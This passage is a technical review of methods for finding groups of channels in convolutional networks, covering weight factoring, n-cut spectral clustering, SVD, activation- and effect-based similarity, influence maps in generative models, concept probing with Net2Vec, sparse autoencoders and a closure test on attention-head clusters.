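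The non-negativity constraint causes the split into two groups. A single non-negative factor can reproduce channels 1 and 2 or channels 3 and 4, but not both, so it leaves at least half of the sum of squared weights unexplained. Even with two factors, each channel doesn't have to belong to only one group. Channel 1 could have loadings of 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 0, since 3×(1, −1) + 1×(−1, 1) is also (2, −2).

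The detector does not treat the two groups separately. At each position it uses only 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − x₄, and it subtracts the value on the right from the value on the left. The real detectors come close to this case, since Schubert and colleagues describe the spatial weights of the two factors as very close to symmetric, with one factor exciting wherever the other inhibits. A single signed factor that roughly measures how fine the texture is at each position would therefore fit much of the same data.

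The clusters also recur from detector to detector, which the non-negativity constraint doesn't explain. A second detector might compare top with bottom. Two non-negative factors would still be enough if it also gave channels 1 and 2 one sign and channels 3 and 4 the other, in the same proportions as the first detector, but not if it paired channel 1 with channel 3 and channel 2 with channel 4. Two factors work across six real detectors, which shows that the input channels largely keep their relative weights, but it doesn't show whether they form one signed group or two opposed ones.

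The tuning curves show that fine and smooth textures excite different channels, so the channels form two groups when sorted by similar response, but their wiring to these detectors makes them closer to two halves of one group. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. The study did not ablate either factor, so it leaves the question of joint causal effect open.

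*Visualizing Weights* lists other drawbacks of factoring. A factor can be as hard to interpret as a polysemantic channel. The ReLU acts on channels, not on factors, so reasoning about what happens after the ReLU becomes messy. If every channel has its own set of factors, the results are hard to combine into a picture of the whole network.

The method can also serve as a quick visual check. Reducing a channel's inputs to three factors, shown as red, green and blue, turns its filter into a small colour picture. In networks that end by averaging over all positions, the picture for every channel in the last layers consists of horizontal bands. Because the whole layer shares this pattern, it is not evidence that some of the channels form a functional group.

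### Where expanded weights cancel out

The high-low frequency detectors feed into various channels in mixed3b, especially boundary detectors. Schubert and colleagues ranked the mixed3b channels by the total strength of the kernels connecting them to the fifteen detectors, and eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. Channel 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries by combining frequency changes with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. A frequency border inhibits other channels where an object ought to continue without a break.

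Many of these later channels respond similarly whichever side has the finer texture. Detectors for fine-to-smooth and smooth-to-fine changes along the same line have nearly opposite incoming weights but similar outgoing weights to 3b:345.

This is also where expanded weights fail. Let l and r be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. One detector computes l − r and the other r − l, each followed by a ReLU, and the boundary detector adds the results:

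$$\max(0,\ l-r) + \max(0,\ r-l) = |l-r|$$

The result is 3 when l = 3 and r = 0, and 0 when l = 3 and r = 3, so it depends on fine texture. But expanded weights ignore the ReLUs, and without them the sum is (l − r) + (r − l) = 0 for every image. *Visualizing Weights* shows the same cancellation in InceptionV1, where conv2d2 89 strongly influences the frequency detectors that feed 3b:345, but its expanded weights to 3b:345 are mostly close to zero. Anyone who grouped channels by expanded weights alone would conclude that the two are barely related.

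The essay suggests looking instead at the gradient for particular images, or at the largest gradient that any image could produce. Both options lose the main advantage of weights, which is that they don't depend on the input.

### Dividing a whole network into clusters

Factoring the inputs to fifteen similar detectors requires someone to have found those detectors first. Clustering methods try to avoid this step by dividing all the channels of a network into groups at once. Ideally, channels would have strong connections within their group and none to other groups. Listing the channels group by group would then arrange the weight matrix into separate blocks along its diagonal. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) describes this ideal and notes that real networks do not fit it exactly. Clustering methods therefore look for the division that comes closest.

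Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn a convolutional network into a graph with one node per channel. The edge between two channels in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the sum of the absolute values in the kernel that links them:

$$A_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} |V_{a,b,i,j}|$$

This discards the positions and signs of the weights. In the example with four input channels, the edges to the detector would have weights of 4, 2, 4 and 2, and nothing would distinguish channel 1 from channel 3. The graph can represent how strongly two channels interact, but not whether one excites or inhibits the other.

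To score a division into clusters X₁ to Xₖ, Filan and colleagues use the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster i. The denominator is the cluster's volume, the sum of the edge weights at each of its channels, which counts each edge inside the cluster twice. A low n-cut means little weight crosses between clusters. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that crosses its boundary.

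Suppose channels 1 and 2 feed channels 3 and 4. The edges 1–3 and 2–4 have weight 4, and the edges 1–4 and 2–3 have weight 1. For the clusters {1, 3} and {2, 4}, each cluster has volume 10 and the two weak edges run between them, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. For {1, 4} and {2, 3}, it is 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6. Grouping the channels by layer gives 10/10 + 10/10 = 2, the worst possible score, because this graph has no edges within a layer. Minimising the n-cut therefore favours clusters that span at least two layers, as a deep circuit must.

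Finding the best division of a large graph is computationally intractable, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each channel's total edge weight. The method computes the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the k smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every channel, and strongly connected channels get similar numbers. In the small example, the first eigenvector is constant, and the second assigns 1, −1, 1 and −1 to the four channels, which groups channel 1 with channel 3 and channel 2 with channel 4. In a real network, the method treats each channel's k numbers as coordinates and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to group channels that lie close together.

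Any uneven set of weights will produce some clusters, so the score needs a baseline. Filan and colleagues randomly reassigned the edge weights among the pairs of channels in each layer, clustered the shuffled graph and repeated this many times. A network counts as relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of nearly all its shuffles. The comparison for networks trained on ImageNet used 100 shuffles and 12 clusters. The last two columns below divide the n-cut by 12:

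| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Share crossing | Share crossing in shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All six networks are more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, so the effect is reliable, but it is small. In VGG-16, the n-cut lies more than 20 standard deviations below the shuffled mean, yet about two thirds of a typical cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but its shuffles score almost as low. Filan and colleagues attribute its low score to its modular architecture, which is related to that of InceptionV1.

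Smaller convolutional networks gave less consistent results. Those trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were more clusterable than their shuffles only when training penalized large weights in one particular way and did not include pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Versions of VGG trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, mostly failed the test unless training combined pruning with dropout, which randomly switches off channels. The score also depends on choices that have little to do with the task. In *Activation Functions*, a small study of networks without convolutions, Aswani and Sethi (2020) replaced the ReLU in a digit classifier with a smooth function, and the classifier's n-cut fell from 2.37 to 2.10.

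### Do the clusters do anything?

A cluster of strongly connected channels does not necessarily have a specific function. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity (denser connections within communities than between them) from functional modularity (components that are fairly independent and specialised). The n-cut measures only structural modularity.

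Filan and colleagues also trained fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, about the same gap as for networks trained on real digits. Random labels contain no sub-task that a person could name, so clusters alone can't be evidence of one. Networks that failed to learn the random labels showed no such clustering, which suggests that clusters come with learning of any kind, including rote memorisation.

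Conversely, a network's weights may not reveal a division in the function it has learned. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained fully connected networks on a logical function with two independent halves. Two of the outputs depended only on two of the inputs, and the other two outputs only on the other two inputs. All the networks learned the function perfectly. The weights reflected the division in networks with one hidden layer, but in those with two or three, a statistical test showed no reliable difference in strength between paths within a half and paths between halves.

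The researchers measured strength by absolute weight, so excitation and inhibition could cancel along the irrelevant paths without lowering the score. The two halves became visible when they removed as many units, and then as many connections, as possible during training. The tasks were tiny and mostly logical, which limits what the results show about image classifiers, but they do show that weights can compute separate functions without forming clear clusters.

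*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) investigates whether clusters in image classifiers have functions. The researchers used similar graphs with 16 or 32 clusters and split each cluster into single-layer pieces, which they call subclusters. They compared each subcluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A subcluster counts as important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy more than removing a random group does. It counts as coherent if its channels respond to related things. The researchers measured coherence in several ways, including how strongly the whole subcluster responds to an image generated to activate it as much as possible.

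Hod and colleagues combined the results for a network by expressing each subcluster's rank among its random groups as a percentile and averaging the negative logarithms of these percentiles. Chance would give an average of 0.98. A subcluster that beats all 19 random groups has a value of about 3.7, so a few outstanding subclusters can raise the average even if most are ordinary. The team therefore also reported how the typical subcluster compared with random groups.

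In VGG-16, trained on ImageNet and clustered by its weights, average importance was 2.54, and removing a typical subcluster reduced accuracy roughly one and a half times as much as removing a random group. In the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, average importance was 1.50, but removing a typical subcluster reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing a random group, because a few subclusters were important and many were not. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern less strongly.

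The subclusters were usually more coherent than random groups, as measured by how strongly one image could activate them, but the difference averaged less than 10% in VGG-16. Removing a subcluster from VGG-16 harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random group did, so the subclusters were not specialised for particular classes. Hod and colleagues infer that they perform sub-tasks that serve many classes. This fits what is known about curve and boundary detectors, but the experiments didn't identify any of the sub-tasks.

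Like the graph, the coherence test discards signs. It adds up the absolute values of the activations before the ReLU, so an image that strongly inhibits half the channels scores as well as one that excites them all. A subcluster of fine-texture and smooth-texture channels could therefore pass as coherent even if no texture activates both halves. Hod and colleagues also divided the clusters by layer, so no test covered a whole cluster, and the study can't show that channels in different layers compute one thing together. They recommend the method for screening for groups that deserve closer study, and the evidence supports that use. Clustering by correlated activations instead of weights made no clear difference to the results.

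### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps the signs and lets a channel belong to several groups. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, write each filter of a layer as one long row, so that the layer becomes a matrix with a row for each output channel and a column for each weight in a filter. They then factor it:

$$\overline{W} = U S V^{T} = \sum_i s_i\, u_i\, v_i^{T}$$

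Each vᵢ is a pattern across all the input channels within the filter's window, and each uᵢ is a weighted set of output channels that respond to that pattern. The singular value sᵢ measures how strongly the layer amplifies the pattern. Praggastis and colleagues propose studying the vectors with the largest singular values instead of individual channels.

Another way to turn a convolution into a matrix uses separate rows for every position in the image. For the second layer of VGG-16, that matrix has about 3.2 million singular values, while the paper's smaller matrix has 64. A published measure based on singular values also predicted the test accuracy of various networks better when computed from the smaller matrix. This supports using the smaller matrix, but it doesn't show that individual singular vectors have a meaning.

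In the earlier example with four input channels, SVD finds a single singular value, √20, and a group with the proportions 2, 1, −2 and −1. NMF's constraint rules out this single signed factor. But SVD requires its vectors to be perpendicular to one another, and the features of a network in superposition can't all be at right angles. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors within their plane is equally valid. Praggastis and colleagues report that exact ties don't occur in practice, but when two values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their vectors a long way.

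*Branch Specialization* ignored the signs of the weights in its SVD of InceptionV1's first two layers, so the SVD, like the n-cut, shows which channels interact but not whether they excite or inhibit one another.

### Dividing weights instead of channels

Spectral clustering puts every channel in exactly one cluster, which is a poor fit for polysemantic channels. Some newer methods divide the weights instead. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) looks for directions in a network's parameter space that correspond to subnetworks. It also describes a related method, Attribution Parameter Decomposition, which requires the subnetworks' weights to sum approximately to those of the original network. A single kernel can then belong partly to one subnetwork and partly to another, so a channel such as 4e:55 could be part of one subnetwork for cats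 and another for cars.

Other researchers change the network to make its groups easier to read. *Visualizing Weights* pointed out that every channel has a long tail of small weights of unknown importance, and suggested that sparse networks might remove the problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse language models, with most weights fixed at zero. The circuits they isolated for simple tasks often contained units that matched natural concepts, with only a few connections between them. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* penalises connections between distant units to encourage modules in reinforcement learning networks. These results don't show that ordinary networks, such as InceptionV1, contain equally clear groups.

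Newer methods do not remove the need to test function separately from structure either. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined methods that search for the subgraph behind a given behaviour. They kept the task the same and changed only the input statistics. The methods returned different circuits that looked specialised for different inputs, but these structural differences did not correspond to differences in function. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

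## Grouping channels by what they respond to and affect

A network's weights are the same for every image, but each image switches on a different set of ReLUs, and the weights alone don't show which ones. Researchers therefore also group channels by running the network on many images and comparing either what the channels respond to or how changing them affects the output.

### From activations to clusters

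To group channels by their activations, researchers record every channel's activations over many images, choose a measure of how similar two records are, run a clustering algorithm on the similarities, and label each cluster by looking at what activates it.

Each of the 480 channels in mixed3b has 28×28 = 784 activation values per image, or 7.84 million over 10,000 images. Pooling over positions can shorten this record by keeping only the mean or maximum of each grid. But pooling discards where a channel fired, so two channels can look alike even if they never fire in the same place.

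Suppose channel H responds to dogs' heads and channel T to their tails. Each has a 2×2 grid, and there are three images, the last of which contains no dog:

$$H:\ \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}0&8\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad T:\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\8&0\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

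Averaged over positions, both channels have the values 1, 2, 0 across the images, so their correlation is 1. Compared at each of the twelve positions, their correlation is −0.18. The first correlation is high because heads and tails occur in the same images, and the second is slightly negative because they occur in different places. Which correlation matters depends on the next layer. A 1×1 convolution combines only values at the same position, so it can't add these two responses together, but a kernel wide enough to cover both positions can.

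The similarity measure also affects which channels are grouped together. Covariance gives more weight to channels whose activations vary a lot, while correlation puts all channels on the same scale. Taking the absolute value of either one groups channels that exclude each other as well as channels that fire together.

The correlation between channels also depends on the images used to measure it. Snow and skis often appear in the same photographs, so a snow channel and a ski channel would correlate even if the network computed them separately and used them for different purposes. Adding photographs of snow without skis would lower the correlation without changing the network.

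### Responding alike and acting alike

Two channels can respond to the same images and still have different effects on the output. In this small example, four channels see four images and feed two outputs:

| Channel | Activation on images 1 to 4 | Weight to output 1 | Weight to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 1 |

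By their responses, P belongs with Q and R with S. By their effects, P belongs with R and Q with S.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these two kinds of similarity upstream and downstream. One of their upstream measures is the absolute covariance of two units' activations h over K inputs. One of their downstream measures compares how the network's outputs y change when each unit's activation changes slightly:

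$$s^{\text{up}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K-1}\Big|\sum_{k}(h_{i,k}-\bar h_i)(h_{j,k}-\bar h_j)\Big|,\qquad s^{\text{down}}_{ij}=\frac1K\Big|\sum_k\sum_o\frac{\partial y_{o,k}}{\partial h_{i,k}}\,\frac{\partial y_{o,k}}{\partial h_{j,k}}\Big|$$

In the example, the upstream similarity is 4/3 for P and Q and 0 for P and R. The downstream similarity is 0 for P and Q and 1 for P and R. Lange and colleagues added a second upstream measure, which compares how sensitive two units are to small changes in the input, and a second downstream measure, which uses the second derivatives of the training loss. They also used a normalised version of each of these four measures, making eight.

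To turn similarities into clusters, they looked for the division with the highest modularity score, a standard quantity in network science:

$$M=\sum_c\big(e_c-a_c^2\big)$$

Here e is the share of all similarity that is between members of cluster c, and a is the cluster's share of the total when each unit gets half the similarity of every pair it belongs to. With the upstream similarities in the example, the clusters {P, Q} and {R, S} score 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. The clusters {P, R} and {Q, S} score 2 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.5, although they would be the best clusters by downstream similarity.

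Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and discarded 21 that performed badly. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the researchers used 30 different settings for regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). The upstream measures usually produced clusters similar to one another's, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. The researchers had expected all eight measures to produce roughly the same clusters.

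Much of the agreement among the downstream measures already existed in untrained networks, whereas the upstream measures came to agree only through training. Anyone who groups channels by their effects should therefore check whether an untrained network gives similar groups. The networks were fully connected and the task was simple, so the amount of disagreement may be different for convolutional channels. But it follows from the definitions that the two kinds of similarity can disagree, as the example shows.

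In the same experiments, dropout raised the modularity score more than any other kind of regularisation, while the number of clusters hardly changed. Lange and colleagues infer that dropout produces near-copies of units, perhaps because a copy can replace a unit that dropout switches off. They suggest that this may also be why Filan and colleagues found stronger clustering of weights with dropout. A high modularity score can therefore come from redundant units, even if the clusters don't perform different functions.

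### Influence maps

An image classifier outputs a list of class scores, which doesn't show where in the picture a channel matters. In a network that generates images, the output is a picture, so each channel's effect is visible. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, used this to group channels by what they affect and then intervened on the groups.

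They generated two images from random inputs z₁ and z₂, and then generated the first one again with one channel's activations copied from the second. The average absolute change at each pixel, over many such pairs, is the channel's influence map. For a group of channels E, the map is

$$\text{IM}(E)=\mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\,\big|\,Y_{E\leftarrow z_2}(z_1)-Y(z_1)\,\big|$$

where Y is the generated image and the arrow marks the copied channels. Because the replacement values come from a real run of the network, this is a form of resampled ablation.

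To find groups, Besserve and colleagues smoothed each channel's map, kept only the quarter of pixels where influence was strongest, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the maps. They assigned each channel to the factor that contributed most to its map. In a network that generates faces, three factors produced groups for the background, the face and the hair. When they repeated the clustering on partly different sets of channels, the shared channels received the same label more than 90% of the time. With four groups, the labels were considerably less consistent.

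They then replaced the whole face group at once, which transferred one person's facial features to another with no visible seam and left the hair unchanged. This is better evidence that the group has a function than the clusters alone, because replacing an arbitrary set of channels need not produce a coherent picture.

The reason why such a swap might work leads to a stricter definition of a module. Let 𝒱 be the set of all combinations of activations that a layer can produce. A group E is modular if every value it can take is compatible with every value that the remaining channels can take:

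$$\mathcal V=\mathcal V_E\times\mathcal V_{\text{rest}}$$

The identical copies A₁ and A₂ from the earlier example show why a single channel can fail this test. No image makes A₁ equal to 5 while A₂ is 0, so neither copy is modular alone, but the pair can be. The definition applies to groups whose members must change together, even if they don't respond alike.

An influence map shows only where a channel acts, so a channel that widens the mouth and another that darkens the skin around it would have similar maps. Location predicts content well in portraits, where hair and faces are usually in the same places, but it would predict content less well in photographs of arbitrary scenes. The evidence that the swaps worked is also largely visual, although a standard measure of image quality showed only a mild decline in one network.

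In that network, a deeper face generator called BEGAN, changing a group of channels in one layer had little noticeable effect. To transfer hair or facial features, Besserve and colleagues had to change the channels of the same cluster in two successive layers. They suspect this was because the network has more layers. In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of objects, intervening on two successive layers also worked better than intervening on one, and it could, for example, combine the texture of a teddy bear with the colour of a koala. In these networks, a group of channels in a single layer was too small to control the feature.

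### Groups that represent a named concept

A different approach is to start from a concept, such as "dog", and ask which channels represent it. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did this for over a thousand concepts in Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for objects, parts, materials, colours and scenes. For 682 of the concepts, the labels mark the pixels that show them.

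Their method learns one weight per channel for each concept. It first reduces every channel to a yes-or-no map of the positions where the activation is among the channel's highest 0.5%. It then predicts whether the concept is present at a position from a weighted sum of these maps:

$$\hat L(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\cdot\mathbf 1[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

Here A is the activation of channel k, T is its threshold, and σ is a function that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The score is the intersection over union, which is the number of positions in both the prediction and the label divided by the number in at least one of them. If a dog covers 10 positions and the prediction covers 12, of which 8 are correct, the score is 8/14 ≈ 0.57.

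The learned combination was at least as good as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 91.6% in its first. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few examples or very small objects, for which the weights were hard to learn. Weighted combinations also improved the scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, including InceptionV1, and five- to sixfold in versions of AlexNet trained without labels.

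To estimate how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only those with the largest weights and retrained the combination. Performance at marking a concept's position peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether an image contained the concept required about 15 channels for scenes, and performance for most other categories levelled off by 50. The number of channels needed therefore varies by concept and task, even within one layer. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses the 16-channel version as a baseline for newer methods.

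The figures show how many channels are enough to decode a concept from a layer. They don't show that the network itself decodes it this way, and several different sets of 16 channels might do equally well. For instance, if two channels are near-duplicates, the learned weight can fall on either. Fong and Vedaldi didn't remove the selected channels to test whether later layers depend on them.

Their comparison of concepts also illustrates the effect of pooling. Each concept has a list of weights, and the angle between two lists measures how similar the concepts are. When the weights had to mark a concept's position in the image, the concepts closest to "dog" were "cat" (a similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction) and "horse" (0.73). When the weights used each channel's average over the image, the closest were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). Averaging thus tends to group things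 that occur in the same image, while marking positions tends to group things that look alike. The contrast isn't complete, because "muzzle" was also close to "dog" when the weights marked positions. Pooling was also not the only difference between the two versions, since only the first reduced the activations to yes or no.

Channels also serve several concepts each. About 15% of the channels in AlexNet's first layer were each the best single channel for marking the positions of at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was inevitable, since there were 682 concepts and only 64 channels, an average of 10.7 concepts per channel. In the last convolutional layer, channel 66 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. One could say that three concepts share it, or that it represents a single concept, the torso of a farm animal, for which Broden has no label.

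### Linking channels by meaning

In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu use WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to fill in missing labels. For example, because dogs and cats are both animals, the area labelled "animal" is the union of the areas labelled "dog" and "cat". They expanded Broden's 672 object labels to 1,177 concepts this way, without annotating more images.

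Massidda and Bacciu also changed the measure that matches channels to concepts. Intersection over union is highest for a channel that responds to one concept and little else, so it can miss some of the concepts that a polysemantic channel responds to. They measured what share of a concept's area activates the channel. For channel 196 in the last block of ResNet-18, the best match was "house" by intersection over union, at 0.098, and "bandstand" by their measure, at 0.631.

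They used these matches to build groups that span several layers. Two matched channels are linked if one comes before the other in the network and their concepts' similarity in WordNet meets a threshold. They call each set of channels connected by these links a neural circuit. A low threshold merges everything into a single group.

One such circuit, in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, contains 27 channels matched to six clothing concepts, such as "shirt" and "trouser". Removing all 27 channels lowered the network's top-five accuracy (how often the right scene was among its top five guesses) by 8 percentage points on clothing stores, 6 on gift shops and 5 on dressing rooms. Accuracy on most of the 365 kinds of scene fell only slightly, if at all. As a control, Massidda and Bacciu removed only the channels matched to "jersey", the most common concept in the circuit. Accuracy on clothing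 stores then fell by 5 points, and the five worst-affected scenes included hardware stores and castles.

The first experiment is evidence of specificity, one of the four criteria for a functional group. Its control is weaker than it looks, because removing some of a group's channels should do less damage than removing all of them. A random set of 27 channels from the same layers would have been a better control.

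A larger problem is that the weights play no part in forming the group. Two channels for shirts and trousers would be linked even if the network could not pass information from one to the other. Massidda and Bacciu partly tested for this by learning a direction for each concept in ResNet-18 and measuring how often a small increase along one direction raised the activation of a later one. On their scale of −0.5 to 0.5, "vertebrate" had an influence of 0.368 on "placental mammal" in a later layer, which means the influence was positive for about 87% of the area that showed placental mammals. When they assigned the concepts at random, the average influence was zero. So in this network, similar meaning did go together with influence between layers, at least for the learned directions.

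### Weighted groups from sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec can find only concepts that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations alone, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. It approximates the list x of a layer's activations at one position by a constant plus a weighted sum of directions:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\max(0,\ e_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

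Each direction d is a weighted group of channels, and f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training chooses all the quantities other than x so as to keep two things small, the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total strength of the features:

$$\Big\|x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The penalty on total strength groups channels together. Suppose two channels both have the value 2. The autoencoder can represent them with the separate directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 2, for a total of 4. It can also use a single direction with equal parts of both channels, (1, 1)/√2, at a strength of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the single direction because its penalty is lower. Grouping the channels is correct if one feature drives both. But the penalty is also lower if two unrelated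 features often occur together, and the autoencoder may then learn a direction for their combination that corresponds to neither feature.

Gorton trained autoencoders on InceptionV1 using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image, which avoids the problem with pooling. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often. Training used five billion sets of activations.

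The clearest result is still the set of curve features that fill the gaps between the known detectors in mixed3b. To test them, Gorton drew artificial curves with many orientations and radii and measured how strongly each feature responded. Some features closely matched known detectors, while others peaked at orientations where no single channel does, so inspecting individual channels could not have found them.

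Another example is channel 3b:376, which responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries of the same orientation. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic survey. The curve result is strong evidence that the features respond to curves, but it doesn't show how later layers use them.

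### How reliable are the features?

Criticism of sparse autoencoders has grown since, mostly from work on language models. In a research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the features help detect users who intend harm, including users who disguise it in ways the detector has not seen before. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, did better than a probe that used only a few autoencoder features. The team concluded that current autoencoders had not captured the concepts needed for this task, and gave research on them lower priority. The features did help the team notice misleading patterns in its data.

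Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect decomposition into understandable features might not produce a better classifier. This is a fair point about what the experiment can show, but the team also cited other studies in which autoencoders had failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. Both sides accepted that the features can be useful for generating hypotheses, and Gorton's results are also most safely read as hypotheses.

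There is little agreement on how to measure whether a feature in an image model is interpretable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) identifies a lack of tests against known concepts in complex images. Bozoukov recommended automating feature interpretation to understand InceptionV1 as a whole, which makes a reliable automatic score more important.

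In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided images into 16 patches and had one model caption each patch. A language model then guessed a feature's meaning from the captions and activations of a few images, and used this guess to predict the feature's activations in other images. They scored the guess by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

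Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that people can understand the features. The score also didn't correlate with an established measure of whether a feature responds to one kind of image, and most of the other measures were also inconsistent with one another. Sparser autoencoders tended to have more similar directions, although the theory behind the method predicts that sparse features have nearly perpendicular directions.

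The features may still be meaningful despite these results, because captions lose visual detail and a low score may reflect a poor caption. In a survey of 16 people, the automatic scores correlated with the human ones at 0.62, but this is based on 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87. In addition, all the image models were transformers, a different type of network from the one Gorton studied.

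In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) examined ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, trained to identify aircraft. Several features in its final stage matched recognisable parts of aircraft. Sharma also suppressed selected features and measured the effect on the network's class scores, a step towards testing what the features do. However, some features remained polysemantic, and their locations in the image were imprecise.

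### The closure test

Any method that groups units by their responses can group units that have no combined effect on the output. Suppose the two copies of channel A had outgoing multipliers of 1 and −1. Their activations would correlate perfectly, but they would contribute 37 and −37 to the output, so removing both would change nothing. Units may also activate together because they share an input, even though other parts of the network can do the same job without them.

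Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested how often this matters for attention heads in language models, not channels in convolutional networks. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another.

For each head, Xu measured how strongly it focused on any single position in 2,000 texts, and recorded its state as above or below its own median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how well each head's state could be predicted from the states of all the others, and grouped strongly linked heads with spectral clustering. Labels from earlier work on what the heads attend to helped Xu choose the number of clusters and which cluster to test, so the procedure used some prior knowledge.

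The closure test sets the outputs of all the heads in a cluster to zero and compares the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same size. A cluster passes if removing it makes predictions worse, and by clearly more than the random removals do. Xu measured accuracy, the model's raw score for the correct next word, and the loss, which rises when the model gives that word a lower probability.

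| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | pass |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | fail |

In OLMo 1B, removing five heads from the first layer did as much damage on artificial text as removing all 16. In Pythia 1B, the loss on natural text barely changed, so the pass depends on the other measures. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, and the raw score for the correct word fell from 12.19 to 9.19. Xu attributes the small change in loss to later layers partly making up for the missing heads.

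With only five random sets for comparison, even a cluster with no special role has a one-in-six chance of doing more damage than all of them. The clusters in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B did more damage than all five sets in all four tests. If the tests were independent, this would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 times.

The failure occurred in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through a few of its many subnetworks. On natural text, clustering all the inputs together found no structure that matched the heads' known roles. Xu then sorted the inputs by the subnetworks they used and found such structure in one of the groups. Ten random sortings all gave weaker results. Yet removing the 22 heads of the best cluster improved the model's predictions, and did so more on the other inputs than on the group where Xu had found the cluster. So the heads were statistically related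 but did not form a circuit that the model needed for those inputs.

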